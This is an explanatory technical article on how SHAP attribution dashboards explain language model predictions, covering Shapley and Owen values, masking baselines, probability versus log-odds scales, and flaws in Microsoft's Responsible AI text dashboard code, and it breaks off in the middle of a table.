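# SHAP dashboards for explaining language model predictions

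## What a SHAP score is and what a dashboard shows

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models, and a software library that implements them. It assigns each part of a model's input a number, called an attribution, that measures how much that part raised or lowered the model's output. In text, the parts are usually tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads. A SHAP dashboard colors the text according to these numbers, and people use it to try to find out which words made the model give its answer.

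*Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, a demonstration notebook in the SHAP library's documentation, uses a small language model to classify film and television reviews as positive or negative. One reviewer, a science-fiction fan, complains of cheap cardboard sets and stilted dialogue. The model still gives the label "positive" a probability of 92.4%, and anyone relying on the model would want to know why.

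The screen shows the review on a coloured background. Red marks text that pushed the output towards "positive", and blue marks text that pushed it away. A force plot above the review is a horizontal bar whose red and blue segments account for the difference between a starting value, here 0.437, and the model's actual output, 0.924. The largest segment, +0.268, belongs to the word "good", from a sentence near the end in which the reviewer concedes that some people think *Babylon 5* is good science fiction. That word accounts for more than half of the net increase. Among the blue segments, "who" (−0.049) lowers the output more than "painfully one-dimensional" (−0.028), although a human reader would give the latter more weight.

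Dashboards commonly add a bar chart that sorts the scores for a single prediction by size, and a second chart that ranks tokens over many predictions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) attributes the appeal of such highlighting to the visible link between a prediction and particular pieces of the input. This link is easy to see, but the meaning of the score behind each colour takes longer to explain.

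### From a sentence to a set of numbers

A feature is any part of the input that receives a score. It can be a token, a word, a sentence or a passage, and the person who sets up the explanation chooses which. A coalition is a subset of the features that the software keeps while it removes the others. If each word is a feature, a two-word sentence has four coalitions: both words, only the first, only the second, and neither.

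The value function, written v, gives each coalition one number. To find v for a coalition, the software deletes every other feature or masks it with a neutral token, then runs the model on the result and records one chosen output, such as the probability of "positive". The same method works for a model that writes text. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a blog essay, treats a large language model as a classifier whose labels are all the tokens it could produce next. In the essay's example, the model is given "Is this the Krusty Krab?" and assigns "No" a probability of about 36%. Once a user picks "No" as the output to explain, each of the eight input tokens can receive a score for it.

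The baseline is the input with every feature removed, and the model's output on it, v(∅), is the starting value of the force plot. Game theorists usually set the value of an empty coalition to zero, but Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP* that this does not suit a language model, because an empty string is still a valid input and the model still responds to it. The film-review classifier gives "positive" a probability of 43.7% when it has none of the review's words. The +0.268 for "good" is therefore 26.8 percentage points added to that baseline, not 27% of the decision.

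More than one value function is defensible. Software can replace a missing word with a fixed substitute, average the model's output over many substitutes drawn without regard to the rest of the sentence, or average only over substitutes that fit the words it has kept. The two kinds of average generally give different scores when features are statistically dependent, as words in a sentence are. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution. Two dashboards can therefore show different scores for the same sentence and model even if neither contains an error.

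### The Shapley value

The rule that turns coalition values into scores comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper *A Value for n-Person Games*, which deals with how to divide what several players earn together so that each player's share reflects his or her contribution. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, restated the rule as a procedure. The players arrive one at a time in a random order, and each player's share is the amount he or she adds to the total on arrival, averaged over all possible orders.

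One of Shapley's examples is a market in gloves, where a matching pair sells for a dollar and a single glove is worth nothing. Suppose two people own a right glove each and a third owns the only left glove. The three can arrive in six orders. A given right-glove owner completes a pair in only one of them, when the left-glove owner arrives first and the other right-glove owner arrives last, so each right-glove owner's value is 1/6 of a dollar. The left-glove owner gets the remaining 2/3.

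For text, the features take the place of the players and the value function takes the place of the earnings. With N for the set of all n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ(v) = Σ ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The last bracket is what i adds when it joins S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i: there are |S|! ways to arrange the features that come earlier, (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those that come later, and n! orders in total. With three features, for example, the weight is 1/3 for joining the empty coalition, 1/6 for joining each of the two single features, and 1/3 for joining the other two together.

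Four properties make this average attractive as a way of sharing out credit.

| Property | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The scores add up to the output minus the baseline value | Σ φᵢ(v) = v(N) − v(∅) |
| Symmetry | Two features that always add the same amount get the same score | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i and j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v) |
| Null player | A feature that never changes anything gets zero | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S without i, then φᵢ(v) = 0 |
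| Additivity | If a payoff is the sum of two others, so are the scores | φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w) |

Efficiency is the property a dashboard user sees, because it makes the segments of a force plot add up exactly to the gap between baseline and output. Shapley proved that no other rule has all these properties. The proof requires additivity, though additivity rarely matters to someone reading a dashboard, and Naudot and colleagues set it aside because they never combine two games. Sobolev's encyclopedia entry *Shapley value* lists only three axioms from the 1953 paper, because Shapley's version of efficiency already covers null players. It requires that any group which accounts for the whole payoff divides all of it among its members. If a player never adds anything, the group of all players and the group without that player both account for the whole payoff. The shares in each group must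 therefore add up to the same total, so that player's share is zero.

SHAP itself dates from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They were not the first to apply Shapley values to predictions, and they credit three earlier methods that did. Their contribution was to bring a scattered field under one description. An additive explanation, in their definition, has the form

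g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

where each zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing explanation methods all have this form. They then proved that only Shapley values satisfy three requirements at once. The scores must add up to the model's output, and a feature missing from the original input must get zero. The third requirement, consistency, concerns changes to the model: if a new version makes a feature's contribution larger or leaves it the same in every coalition, the feature's score must not fall. They also proposed faster ways to estimate the values, among them KernelSHAP, which fits a weighted regression to coalition values.

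The theorem determines the scores only after someone has chosen a value function, and the axioms don't favour deletion over masking or one baseline over another. It therefore doesn't prove, as is sometimes assumed, that SHAP gives the one correct explanation. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they ask researchers to report those assumptions along with the heat-map.

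### "Not good"

A two-word review is small enough to work out by hand. Take a scale on which positive numbers mean positive sentiment, and suppose that a model gives these values:

v(∅) = 0, v(not) = −1, v(good) = 3, v(not good) = −2

There are two orders in which the words can arrive.

| Order | "not" adds | "good" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | −1 − 0 = −1 | −2 − (−1) = −1 |
| "good", then "not" | −2 − 3 = −5 | 3 − 0 = 3 |
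| Average (Shapley value) | −3 | +1 |

The scores sum to −2, the model's output for the full phrase, as efficiency requires. A dashboard would colour "not" a strong blue and "good" a pale red.

A simpler method is leave-one-out, which removes one feature from the complete input and records how far the output drops, v(N) − v(N without i). For "not" the result is −2 − 3 = −5. For "good" it is −2 − (−1) = −1. Leave-one-out therefore gives "good" a negative score (blue), while SHAP gives it a positive score (red) from the same four numbers.

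The methods disagree because the words interact, meaning that their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Alone, "not" contributes −1 and "good" contributes 3, which add up to 2. The model gives −2 for the pair, so the interaction is −4. The Shapley value splits that evenly, −2 to each word, which gives −1 − 2 = −3 for "not" and 3 − 2 = +1 for "good". Leave-one-out assigns the full −4 to each word, which gives −5 for "not" and −1 for "good". Those add up to −6 instead of −2 because leave-one-out counts the interaction twice.

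Both scores are legitimate, and which one a person needs depends on what they want to know. Leave-one-out suits someone who is thinking of editing the sentence, because it shows that deleting "good" raises the output from −2 to −1. The Shapley value suits someone who wants to divide the whole difference between the baseline and the output among the words, taking into account each word's effect in other combinations. The trouble is that people looking at coloured words more naturally have the editing question in mind. SHAP's *text plot*, the documentation for the coloured display, describes red regions as text that increases the output when included. That is true on average over the coalitions, but not for "good" in the phrase "not good", where including the word lowers the output.

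Leave-one-out can also give misleading scores when the effect of one feature depends on another. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, describes a medical note with two warning signs, either of which is enough for the model to class the patient as urgent. Removing one sign doesn't change the decision, because the other still triggers it, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. If the model's output is 1 with either sign or both and 0 with neither, the Shapley values are 1/2 each. Naudot and colleagues use the opposite case, in which two features have an effect only together. Leave-one-out then gives each feature credit for the full effect, so the scores add up to 2 when the total effect is only 1.

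One score per word cannot show that words interacted, however fairly a method divides the interaction among them. A reader who sees −3 and +1 cannot recover the interaction of −4. Sun makes the same criticism with a fact-checking example, in which the name "Rodney" matters because it appears in both the claim and the evidence, a match that a list of token scores cannot show.

### Why the software has to estimate

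Leave-one-out is cheap. It needs one run of the model on the full input and one more for each feature, so 21 runs for a sentence of 20 words. The exact Shapley value needs the output for every coalition. Each word is either in or out, which doubles the number of coalitions with every word added: n words have 2ⁿ coalitions, and 20 words have 1,048,576. (It could be worse. There are about 2.4 quintillion orders of 20 words, but the value of a coalition does not depend on the order in which its members arrived, so the software can use each value many times over.)

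Delaunay measured between 1.3 and 3.2 seconds per input for 512 coalitions, using decision models designed for speed, which return a probability in one pass instead of writing out an answer. At that rate, all the coalitions of a 20-word sentence would take between 44 minutes and an hour and 49 minutes. Ten more words would multiply the time by 1,024, so even the fastest case would take more than a month.

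Computing exact values is therefore infeasible for ordinary texts. Software either runs the model on a sample of coalitions or reduces their number by grouping words. The SHAP library groups words for text using Owen values, a variant of the Shapley value for grouped features. The number on a dashboard is nearly always an estimate or the answer to a slightly different sharing problem, and the guarantees proved for exact Shapley values do not necessarily apply to it.

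### One prediction and many

Everything so far concerns local explanations, which each explain a single prediction. A global explanation, such as the ranking chart on a dashboard, summarises many predictions. The ranking chart looks like the bar chart for a single prediction, so it is easy to forget that somebody chose how to combine the scores.

The way scores are combined across texts can decide the ranking. An example in SHAP's text plot documentation sums each token's scores over ten film reviews, ignoring their signs. The token "a" ranks as very important, partly because it affects the model and partly because it appears so often. The example then takes each token's largest score in any one review, which removes the advantage of being common but lets a single odd review put a token near the top. When the library has scored a large group of tokens as a unit, the summary divides that score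 equally among them, so a token can enter the ranking with a score that was never measured for it separately.

Averaging scores across reviews is also difficult because positive and negative scores can cancel out. In the demonstration with the disappointed science-fiction fan, "but" scores +0.055, and in the next review it scores −0.114. The plain average is −0.03, which makes the word look unimportant, while the average size is about 0.08. A user couldn't work out from either average what "but" did in either review. A global ranking can show which words a model responds to across a collection of texts, but someone who wants to contest one decision still needs its local scores.

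### Faithful and plausible explanations

When a dashboard highlights "good" in a positive prediction, the explanation looks right but may not be. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They consider it dangerous to confuse the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. The judge would be better off with an explanation that looked wrong than with one that sounds sensible but doesn't match how the model reached its output.

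Jacovi and Goldberg name Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper among the works that blur this distinction, and one of its experiments shows why. Lundberg and Lee told 30 people about a sickness score that is 5 when a patient has either a fever or a cough, 2 when the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. They asked the participants to divide the credit for a score of 2 between the symptoms. The Shapley values are +1 each. (Leave-one-out would give −3 each, since removing either symptom raises the score to 5.) In this task and a similar one about dividing prize money, people's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with two rival methods. This is good evidence that SHAP matches human ideas of fair credit. The participants also knew the complete rule, so they had a sound basis for judging how to divide the credit. Nobody knows the complete rule a language model follows, so human agreement with an explanation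 of its predictions can establish only that the explanation is plausible.

Efficiency does not guarantee a good explanation either. Scores of 0 for "not" and −2 for "good" would also add up to the model's output, but would explain it very poorly.

Researchers can treat a heat-map as a claim and test it. If the highlighted tokens matter, erasing them should weaken the prediction, and keeping only those tokens should preserve it. Sun gives the usual names for these tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In the toy model, "not" has the largest score by size and passes both tests. Removing it changes the output from −2 to 3, and keeping only "not" gives −1, which is still negative. But the tests don't settle whether the score for "good" should be positive or negative. This is because they rely on an assumption, identified by Jacovi and Goldberg, that the parts of the input contribute independently,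 and "not" and "good" plainly do not.

Sun notes that erasing words to test an explanation can leave unnatural text unlike what the model normally handles, so a drop in confidence may come from the damage to the text rather than the loss of those particular words. Different tests can also give different results for the same explanation, and Sun considers faithfulness an unsolved problem. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg argued that a perfectly faithful explanation will probably never exist, because any explanation simplifies the model. They argued that researchers should instead measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input.

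## A sentiment classifier explained with the SHAP library

The science-fiction review has about 130 tokens, too many to follow by hand. SHAP's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, has a shorter example: "What a great movie! ...if you have no taste." A programmer ran this sentence, without the dots, through the library in a debugger and published the intermediate results in a Chinese-language blog post, *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*. The same classifier that scored the science-fiction review misclassifies this sarcastic sentence, giving it a 99.98% probability of being positive.

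The user only has to load the classifier, pass it to SHAP and enter the sentence. For text, the library picks the Partition explainer, which scores groups of tokens and divides each group's score among its members. The blog post covers versions 0.39 and 0.40. The library has since reached version 0.52, but its documentation still describes the same method.

### Tokens, masks and a tree

The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, splits the sentence into eleven (nine words and two punctuation marks) and adds a marker at each end. SHAP never removes these markers, and both score zero.

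SHAP's text masker then produces the altered sentences for the explainer. It takes a list that marks each token as kept or removed, and replaces the removed tokens. According to SHAP's documentation, the default replacement is the tokenizer's mask token, or three dots if the tokenizer has none. This classifier's tokenizer has one, so the baseline is a row of eleven mask tokens. The classifier gives that row a 33.4% probability of being positive.

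The library also sorts the tokens into a tree. It starts from single tokens and repeatedly joins two neighbouring groups, preferring joins that fit the structure of the sentence. Here the two main branches are

(((what a) (great movie)) !) and (((if you) ((have no) taste)) .)

SHAP builds the tree from the text alone, before measuring how much each word affects the classifier's prediction. Words that interact in the model can therefore end up in different branches.

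### How the explainer divides the credit

The explainer first treats each of the two main branches as a single feature, for which it needs four outputs. The blog post gives these as probabilities, and the last column converts them to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p). Log-odds are zero at a probability of 50% and spread out probabilities close to 0 or 1.

| Words the classifier receives | Probability of "positive" | Log-odds |
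|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4% | −0.69 |
| "What a great movie!" | 99.979% | 8.45 |
| "if you have no taste." | 4.6% | −3.03 |
| Both | 99.985% | 8.78 |

"What a great movie!" raises the log-odds by 9.14 when it is added first and by 11.81 when it is added second, so its score is the average, 10.47. "If you have no taste." lowers the log-odds by 2.34 when it is added first and raises them by 0.33 when it is added second, so its score is −1.00. The two scores add up to 9.47, the difference between the baseline and the full output.

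A dashboard would therefore colour the second half of the sentence blue, even though adding "if you have no taste." after the praise makes the classifier slightly more confident that the review is positive. The blue comes entirely from the case in which the insult stands alone, much as "good" was red in "not good" because of the case without "not". The four outputs therefore don't support the conclusion someone could easily draw from the dashboard, that the classifier noticed the sarcasm but gave more weight to the praise.

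The explainer then repeats the procedure inside each branch. In an earlier copy of SHAP's source file *_partition.py*, the program stores, for each group, the set of tokens already present, the model's output with and without the group, and a weight that starts at 1. To split a group, it runs the model twice, adding only the left part and then only the right part. It then adds each part to a queue twice, once with the other part absent and once with it present, each time with half the group's weight. When a group is down to one token, the program adds the weighted change in output to that token's score.

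In the blog post's run, "great movie" received 7.79, "What a" 2.44 and the exclamation mark 0.24. The explainer stopped before splitting the other half of the sentence and divided that half's score of −1.00 equally among its six tokens. It therefore gave "No", "taste" and the full stop −0.167 each without measuring their separate effects.

### Owen values

The Shapley value averages over every order in which the tokens could be added. The Partition explainer uses only orders that respect the tree, which means that once one token in a group is added, the rest of the group must follow before any token outside it. A tree of eleven tokens has ten joins, and either side of each join can come first, which leaves 1,024 of the 39,916,800 possible orders.

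Averages over such restricted orders are called Owen values. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, a method for explaining image classifiers with the same kind of tree, write the calculation as a single rule:

Ωᵢ(Q, T) = ½ Ωᵢ(Q ∪ T₂, T₁) + ½ Ωᵢ(Q, T₁)

Q is the set of tokens already present, and T is a group that splits into T₁, which contains token i, and T₂, which does not. The two halves of the formula correspond to the two possible orders, with T₂ added before or after T₁. When T contains only token i, the value is v(Q ∪ {i}) − v(Q). The source code implements the same procedure, halving the weight at every split.

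Sources differ on what to call the values that the Partition explainer computes. The *Winter Values Thesis*, a master's thesis, credits the rule for one layer of groups to Owen (1977) and its extension to nested groups to Winter (1989). On GitHub, a contributor to the library argued that the explainer therefore computes Winter values. Version 0.48.0, released in June 2025, added an option under that name, according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026). The library's documentation still uses "Owen values" for the nested version.

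The restriction on orders can change the scores completely. Suppose a review contains the words "funny", "clever" and "moving", and a model outputs 1 (positive) if at least two of them are present and 0 otherwise. In any order, the word added second raises the output from 0 to 1 and gets the full credit.

| Order of arrival | Word that gets the credit | Allowed if "funny" and "clever" form a group? |
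|---|---|---|
| funny, clever, moving | clever | Yes |
| clever, funny, moving | funny | Yes |
| moving, funny, clever | funny | Yes |
| moving, clever, funny | clever | Yes |
| funny, moving, clever | moving | No |
| clever, moving, funny | moving | No |

Each word gets the credit in two of the six orders, so the Shapley values are 1/3 each. If the tree joins "funny" and "clever", only the first four orders remain. "Funny" and "clever" then get 1/2 each, and "moving" gets 0 because it can no longer be added between them. If the tree joins "clever" and "moving" instead, "funny" gets 0.

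The model treats the three words identically, and removing either word from a review with only "funny" and "moving" would lose the review its positive label. A score of zero for "moving" therefore depends on how the explainer groups the words as well as on the model. Anyone checking a dashboard built on the Partition explainer needs to see the tree that defines the groups along with the scores.

This example also refutes the claim in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) that Owen values are provably the same as Shapley values. The paper uses such scores to break a model's single grade for a text into grades for its tokens. The two kinds of values do agree for some models, including linear ones, as SHAP's documentation notes, but language models are not linear in their words. In a linear model, each feature has a fixed effect regardless of the others,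 so the order of arrival makes no difference.

There is still a reasonable case for grouping. The same documentation explains that a group receives the credit it would have had as a single feature, so its total does not depend on how the software splits it. "Great movie" means something as a phrase, and how the classifier would respond to "a", "if" and "taste" with everything else missing matters little. Owen values suit someone who wants credit for phrases and agrees with how the tree formed them.

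### What the tree saves

The practical reason for using a tree is that it limits the number of model runs. In a balanced tree, where every group splits into equal halves, each level has twice as many groups as the one above it, and the explainer must test each group with twice as many combinations of other tokens present. The number of runs therefore quadruples from one level to the next. Rashid and colleagues give the total as on the order of 4ᵈ runs for a tree of depth d. A balanced tree of n tokens has a depth of log₂ n, so the total is on the order of n².

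The exact count is 2(n² − 1)/3 runs for the splits, plus one for the baseline and one for the full text.

| Tokens | Runs for exact Owen values, balanced tree | Runs for exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 16 | 172 | 65,536 |
| 128 | 10,924 | About 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

The saving depends on the shape of the tree. If each split removes only one token, the explainer needs all 2ⁿ coalitions, the same as for exact Shapley values. Trees for real sentences fall between this worst case and the best case. The blog post also found that old versions repeated work. The markers at the two ends of a sentence count as tokens in the tree, although removing them changes nothing, so these versions ran the same altered sentence through the model four times.

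Even n² runs are a lot for a long text. The science-fiction review would need about 11,000 runs on a balanced tree, but the default limit in the source code is 500. The explainer therefore ranks groups of tokens by the size of the change they cause, multiplied by their weight, and splits the top group first. When it reaches the limit, it divides each unsplit group's credit equally among its tokens. In SHAP's demonstration notebook, explaining 20 reviews took two and a half minutes, or about eight seconds each.

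A passage with one strongly positive word and one strongly negative word can have a total close to zero, which ranks it low and makes the explainer unlikely to split it. The pale colour then hides the words that a reader would most like to see. In the science-fiction review, nine tokens including "am willing to put up with a lot" share a score of +0.016. The score alone doesn't show whether all nine are unimportant or several important ones cancel out.

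Users can also choose a faster setting that tests each group only with its sibling present, or only with it absent. This takes about two runs per token. For "not good", testing with the sibling present gives the leave-one-out scores, −5 and −1, which sum to −6 instead of the correct total of −2. The library corrects this by adding 2 to each score, which gives −3 and +1, exactly the Shapley values. But the library divides the correction equally among tokens, so a branch of nine tokens gets nine times as much as a branch of one, and the scores are then no longer Owen values.

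### From tokens to coloured words

The text plot shows each unsplit group as one block of colour. Clicking a block shows its total score and the number of tokens in it. One block in SHAP's text plot documentation covers 157 tokens of a review and has a score of −0.086. By default, the plot also merges separately scored tokens if their own effects total less than 1% of an interaction stored for the whole group. This happens mainly with the faster setting.

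Blocks also do not always match whole words, because the tokenizer cuts rare words into pieces. For example, "underfunded," with its comma is four tokens. A dashboard that shows one score per word has to combine the scores of the pieces. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), which uses SHAP to find the words that make a prompt unsafe, adds up the scores of all the pieces that overlap with a word. Adding is sensible because, unlike averaging, it preserves the total, so the word scores still account for the gap between baseline and output.

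The sum of the scores for a word's pieces is not always the score that the word would have received as a single feature. With Owen values, the two are equal if the tree joins the pieces to each other before joining them to anything else, but the library's tree does not guarantee this. In the science-fiction review, one block is "love sci" and the next is "-fi and". The credit for "sci-fi" is split between the two blocks and mixed with the credit for "love" and "and", so adding scores afterwards cannot isolate it.

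### Probability or log-odds

SHAP can explain the model's probability or its log-odds. On either scale, the scores sum to the gap between baseline and output, because efficiency holds for any value function. In the science-fiction review, the positive scores on the probability scale add up to 0.947 and the negative scores to −0.461. Their total is 0.486, which matches the gap of 0.487 except for rounding. The notebook recommends log-odds on the grounds that probabilities are not additive and that converting them makes the scores sum correctly, but the scores do so without the conversion.

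A better argument for log-odds is that probabilities are squeezed together near 0 and 1. Adding "if you have no taste." to "What a great movie!" raises the log-odds by 0.33, but raises the probability by only 0.006 percentage points because it was already almost 100%. On the probability scale, the explainer therefore gives most weight to a word's effect when the predicted probability is near 50%.

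The notebook explains the science-fiction review on both scales, and the results differ a good deal. Where only one run split a phrase, the table shows the sum of the neighbouring blocks' scores.

| Words | Score in probability | Score in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| "good" (near the end) | +0.268 | +1.422 |
| "it is to good" | +0.102 | +1.448 |
| "as Babylon 5 is" | +0.068 | +1.206 |
| "who" | −0.049 | −0.343 |
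| "painfully one-dimensional" | −0.028 | −1.009 |
| "cheap cardboard sets," | −0.022 | −0.609 |
| Whole gap from baseline | +0.487 | +2.753 |

In log-odds, the earlier phrase "it is to good" now has about the same effect as the "good" near the end, and "painfully one-dimensional" has about three times the effect of "who", whereas previously it had a smaller effect. This looks much more like how a person would read the review, but it doesn't prove that the log-odds scores are more faithful. Some of the difference also arises because the explainer concentrates its model evaluations where the output changes most, so it splits different groups when the scale changes.

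Someone who wants to know where 49 percentage points came from needs the probability scale, while log-odds are more useful for comparing the evidence in a text when the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1. Testing which scale more often finds the words that caused a prediction requires cases where the cause is known.

According to SHAP's documentation, the conversion to log-odds is now off by default. The same call returned log-odds in the blog post, which used an old version. Two dashboards built years apart with identical code may therefore use different scales.

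### What replaces a removed word

The notebook also shows how much the results depend on the masker. The classifier gives "I like this movie." log-odds of 5.16. The notebook then replaces "like" and "this", first with mask tokens and then with three dots.

| Text the classifier receives | Log-odds | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| "I like this movie." | 5.16 | 99.4% |
| The same with two mask tokens for "like this" | 0.60 | 64.6% |
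| "I ...movie." | 4.22 | 98.5% |

Replacing "like this" with mask tokens lowers the prediction by 4.56, while replacing it with dots lowers it by 0.94. The phrase accounts for most of the prediction under the first method but hardly matters under the second, even though the model, the sentence and the removed words are the same.

Mask tokens are not neutral either. A fully masked text keeps the length of the original, and the classifier's output varies with that length. The classifier gives a 33.4% probability of "positive" to the eleven mask tokens of the short sentence. With every token masked, the science-fiction review gets 43.7% and the next review in the notebook gets 46.1%.

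Other replacements have their own drawbacks. Deletion turns "not good" into "good", which is normal English, but it turns the film sentence into "I movie." and changes the position of every later word. *TextGenSHAP* (2023), a method for explaining generated text, uses the padding token. Software normally adds this token to short texts to make them all the same length, so a model may never have processed it in the middle of a sentence. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, SHAP's *Text to Multiclass Explanation* replaces each run of removed tokens with one set of three dots. In ordinary writing, these dots suggest hesitation or an omission, and a model may have learned that association.

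Another method is to let a second model fill the gaps with plausible words and to average the classifier's output over many fillings. The text would read normally, but each coalition would take many runs instead of one. The fillings would also introduce sentiment, since "hate this" fits between "I" and "movie" as well as "like this" does. SHAP's text masker instead returns one altered text per coalition.

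Sun's objection that erasure tests feed the model unnatural text therefore applies to SHAP scores as well. Only one of the roughly 500 texts used to explain the science-fiction review is the review itself. The rest contain masked words, but the classifier learned to judge sentiment from unmasked text, so its output on them may be a poor guide to how it handles normal writing. Two classifiers could even give the same output on every review anyone will ever write and still receive different SHAP scores, because they respond differently to rows of mask tokens.

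The objection is weaker for models that saw masked text in training. The classifier here is one of them, since it belongs to the BERT family, whose members first learn language by filling in masked words. But that training hides only a small share of the words in a text, while the explainer often hides half of them and its baseline hides them all.

### Training the model on masked text

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) accept the objection and propose changing the model. They work at Guide Labs, a company that builds language models designed to be explained. In their view, the usual methods, including Lundberg and Lee's, try to explain models that weren't trained to be explained that way.

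Their model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model with eight billion parameters. Masked diffusion models learn to restore missing tokens, whereas most language models learn to predict the next one. In the standard training procedure, the software picks a noise level t between 0 and 1, replaces each token with a mask token with probability t, and penalises the model for wrong guesses about the original tokens. The model thus learns to treat a mask token as the absence of information at that position. When an explainer later removes words by masking them, the result resembles what the model saw in training. The fully masked baseline does too, since all the text is masked at t = 1.

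Such training also gives the masked output a clearer meaning. A model that has learned to predict from whatever text is left should give roughly the average of its predictions over all the words that could plausibly fill the gaps, given the remaining words. This average is one of the value functions that Sarpong and Commey distinguish. Under it, a word that is easy to guess from its neighbours gets little credit when those neighbours are present, even if the model relies on it in the complete text.

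Madsen and colleagues measured how much their approach reduces capability. They trained next-token and diffusion models over a thousandfold range of computing power, with and without an added layer that routes predictions through concepts people can understand. The layer reduced performance by a small amount that did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B, trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens, had an average benchmark performance within roughly 10% of that of open models of similar size that used between 2 and 16 times as much computing power. This is good evidence that a model trained on masked text, with the concept layer added, can still be competitive.

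They also found that their models became easier to interpret as they grew. They measured this at the concept layer, for example by how accurately a model predicts concepts and how much of its output passes through them. These measures do not test whether scores for input tokens pick out the right words. Familiar inputs remove only one source of error from those scores. In the example with "funny", "clever" and "moving", the zero comes from the tree and would remain even if the model handled every masked review perfectly.

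The masking used in training also differs from the masking used in the test. Standard training masks each token independently, which mostly leaves scattered gaps, whereas the Partition explainer removes half a sentence at its first split. The model is therefore trained on fewer long gaps, although a developer could add them to the training data.

The owner of an ordinary sentiment classifier could retrain it on masked reviews to get more trustworthy SHAP scores, but only for predictions made after the retraining. The retrained classifier is a different model, so its scores would not explain why the old one called the science-fiction fan's complaint positive.

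## How Microsoft's and Amazon's tools turn scores into dashboards

A programmer who calls the SHAP library directly can choose the masker, the scale and the limit on model runs. In a finished product, the vendor or a colleague has often made these choices before anyone sees the coloured words. Microsoft and Amazon both document such a product for text. Microsoft's is the Responsible AI text dashboard, an interactive screen in its cloud service, Azure Machine Learning. Its code is part of the open-source Responsible AI Toolbox. Amazon's is SageMaker Clarify, which explains predictions and checks for bias on the machine-learning platform of Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud division.

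Microsoft's product is less settled than Amazon's. According to Microsoft's *Use the responsible AI text dashboard (preview)*, it is in public preview, has no service guarantee and is not recommended for production. Microsoft's main Responsible AI dashboard handles only tabular data, and the company refers people with text models to the Toolbox. Work on the Toolbox seems to have slowed or stopped. Good First Issue's *microsoft/responsible-ai-toolbox*, a listing from December 2025, dates the last code change to 7 February 2025.

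### From a test set to Microsoft's screen

A SHAP explainer has to run the model on altered versions of each text, so a developer supplies the model itself rather than just its stored predictions, along with a training set and a test set. According to Microsoft's *Generate responsible AI text insights with YAML and Python (preview)*, a single job then computes the results and packs them into an object that the dashboard displays. The developer can switch explanations and error analysis on or off separately. The job accepts models that give each text one or several labels, and models that answer questions about a passage.

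The dashboard accepts at most 5,000 test texts. In SHAP's demonstration notebook, scoring each film review took about eight seconds, so 5,000 reviews would take about eleven hours. This is why the software computes the scores in advance. Anyone who later wants scores with a different baseline has to compute them all again.

Microsoft calls its estimator "SHAP text". It splits a text hierarchically and treats each word or token as a feature, which matches the SHAP library's Partition explainer. But Microsoft's page describes SHAP as averaging a feature's contribution over all possible combinations of features, and a hierarchical method uses only some of them. The page also lists "consistency, accuracy, and fairness" among the properties that make SHAP reliable. "Accuracy" here probably means efficiency, which does not guarantee that the right words get the credit.

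Microsoft's guide to the dashboard lists no setting for the baseline or for the number of model runs. A viewer who wants to know what replaced the missing words has to ask the developer or read the code.

### What the viewer can change

The dashboard has a tab for the whole collection of texts and another for individual predictions. On the individual tab, the viewer picks a text from a table, then chooses a class and how many important words to highlight. An older guide, Microsoft's *Responsible AI text dashboard in Azure Machine Learning studio (preview)*, also describes a button that limits the display to positive or negative scores.

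These display settings affect which evidence a person sees. Their code appears in *Individual feature importance interpret QA (#2186)* (Karanth, 2023), a July 2023 change to the Toolbox. At first the screen highlighted no more than half of the words with non-zero scores, rounded up. In "What a great movie! if you have no taste.", that would be at most six of the eleven tokens. The six with the largest scores would be all five tokens of the praise and only one of the six tokens of the insult, so most of the insult would look as if it had no score.

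*Feature-level Approach for the Evaluation of Text Classification Models* describes highlighting in which a stronger colour marks a more important word. Microsoft's code instead used one style for all highlighted words with positive scores and another for those with negative scores. Only the bar chart beside the text showed the size of a score. The code drew every bar at least ten pixels long to keep small ones visible, which could make a score close to zero look larger than it was.

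Karanth's change also made the question-answering chart show the baseline value and the total for the selected part of the answer. The classifier chart showed neither, so viewers couldn't check that the scores added up to the difference between the baseline and the output.

A more serious problem affects the view that combines all classes. The code calls this view "AbsAvg", which suggests that it shows the average absolute value of a word's scores across the classes. Calculating that average means adding up the absolute values and dividing once by the number of classes, but the 2023 code divided after every addition. With three classes, it therefore divided the first value by 27, the second by 9 and the third by 3.

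Suppose a model sorts customer messages into billing, delivery and refunds, in that order.

| Word | Billing | Delivery | Refunds | True average size | Result of the code |
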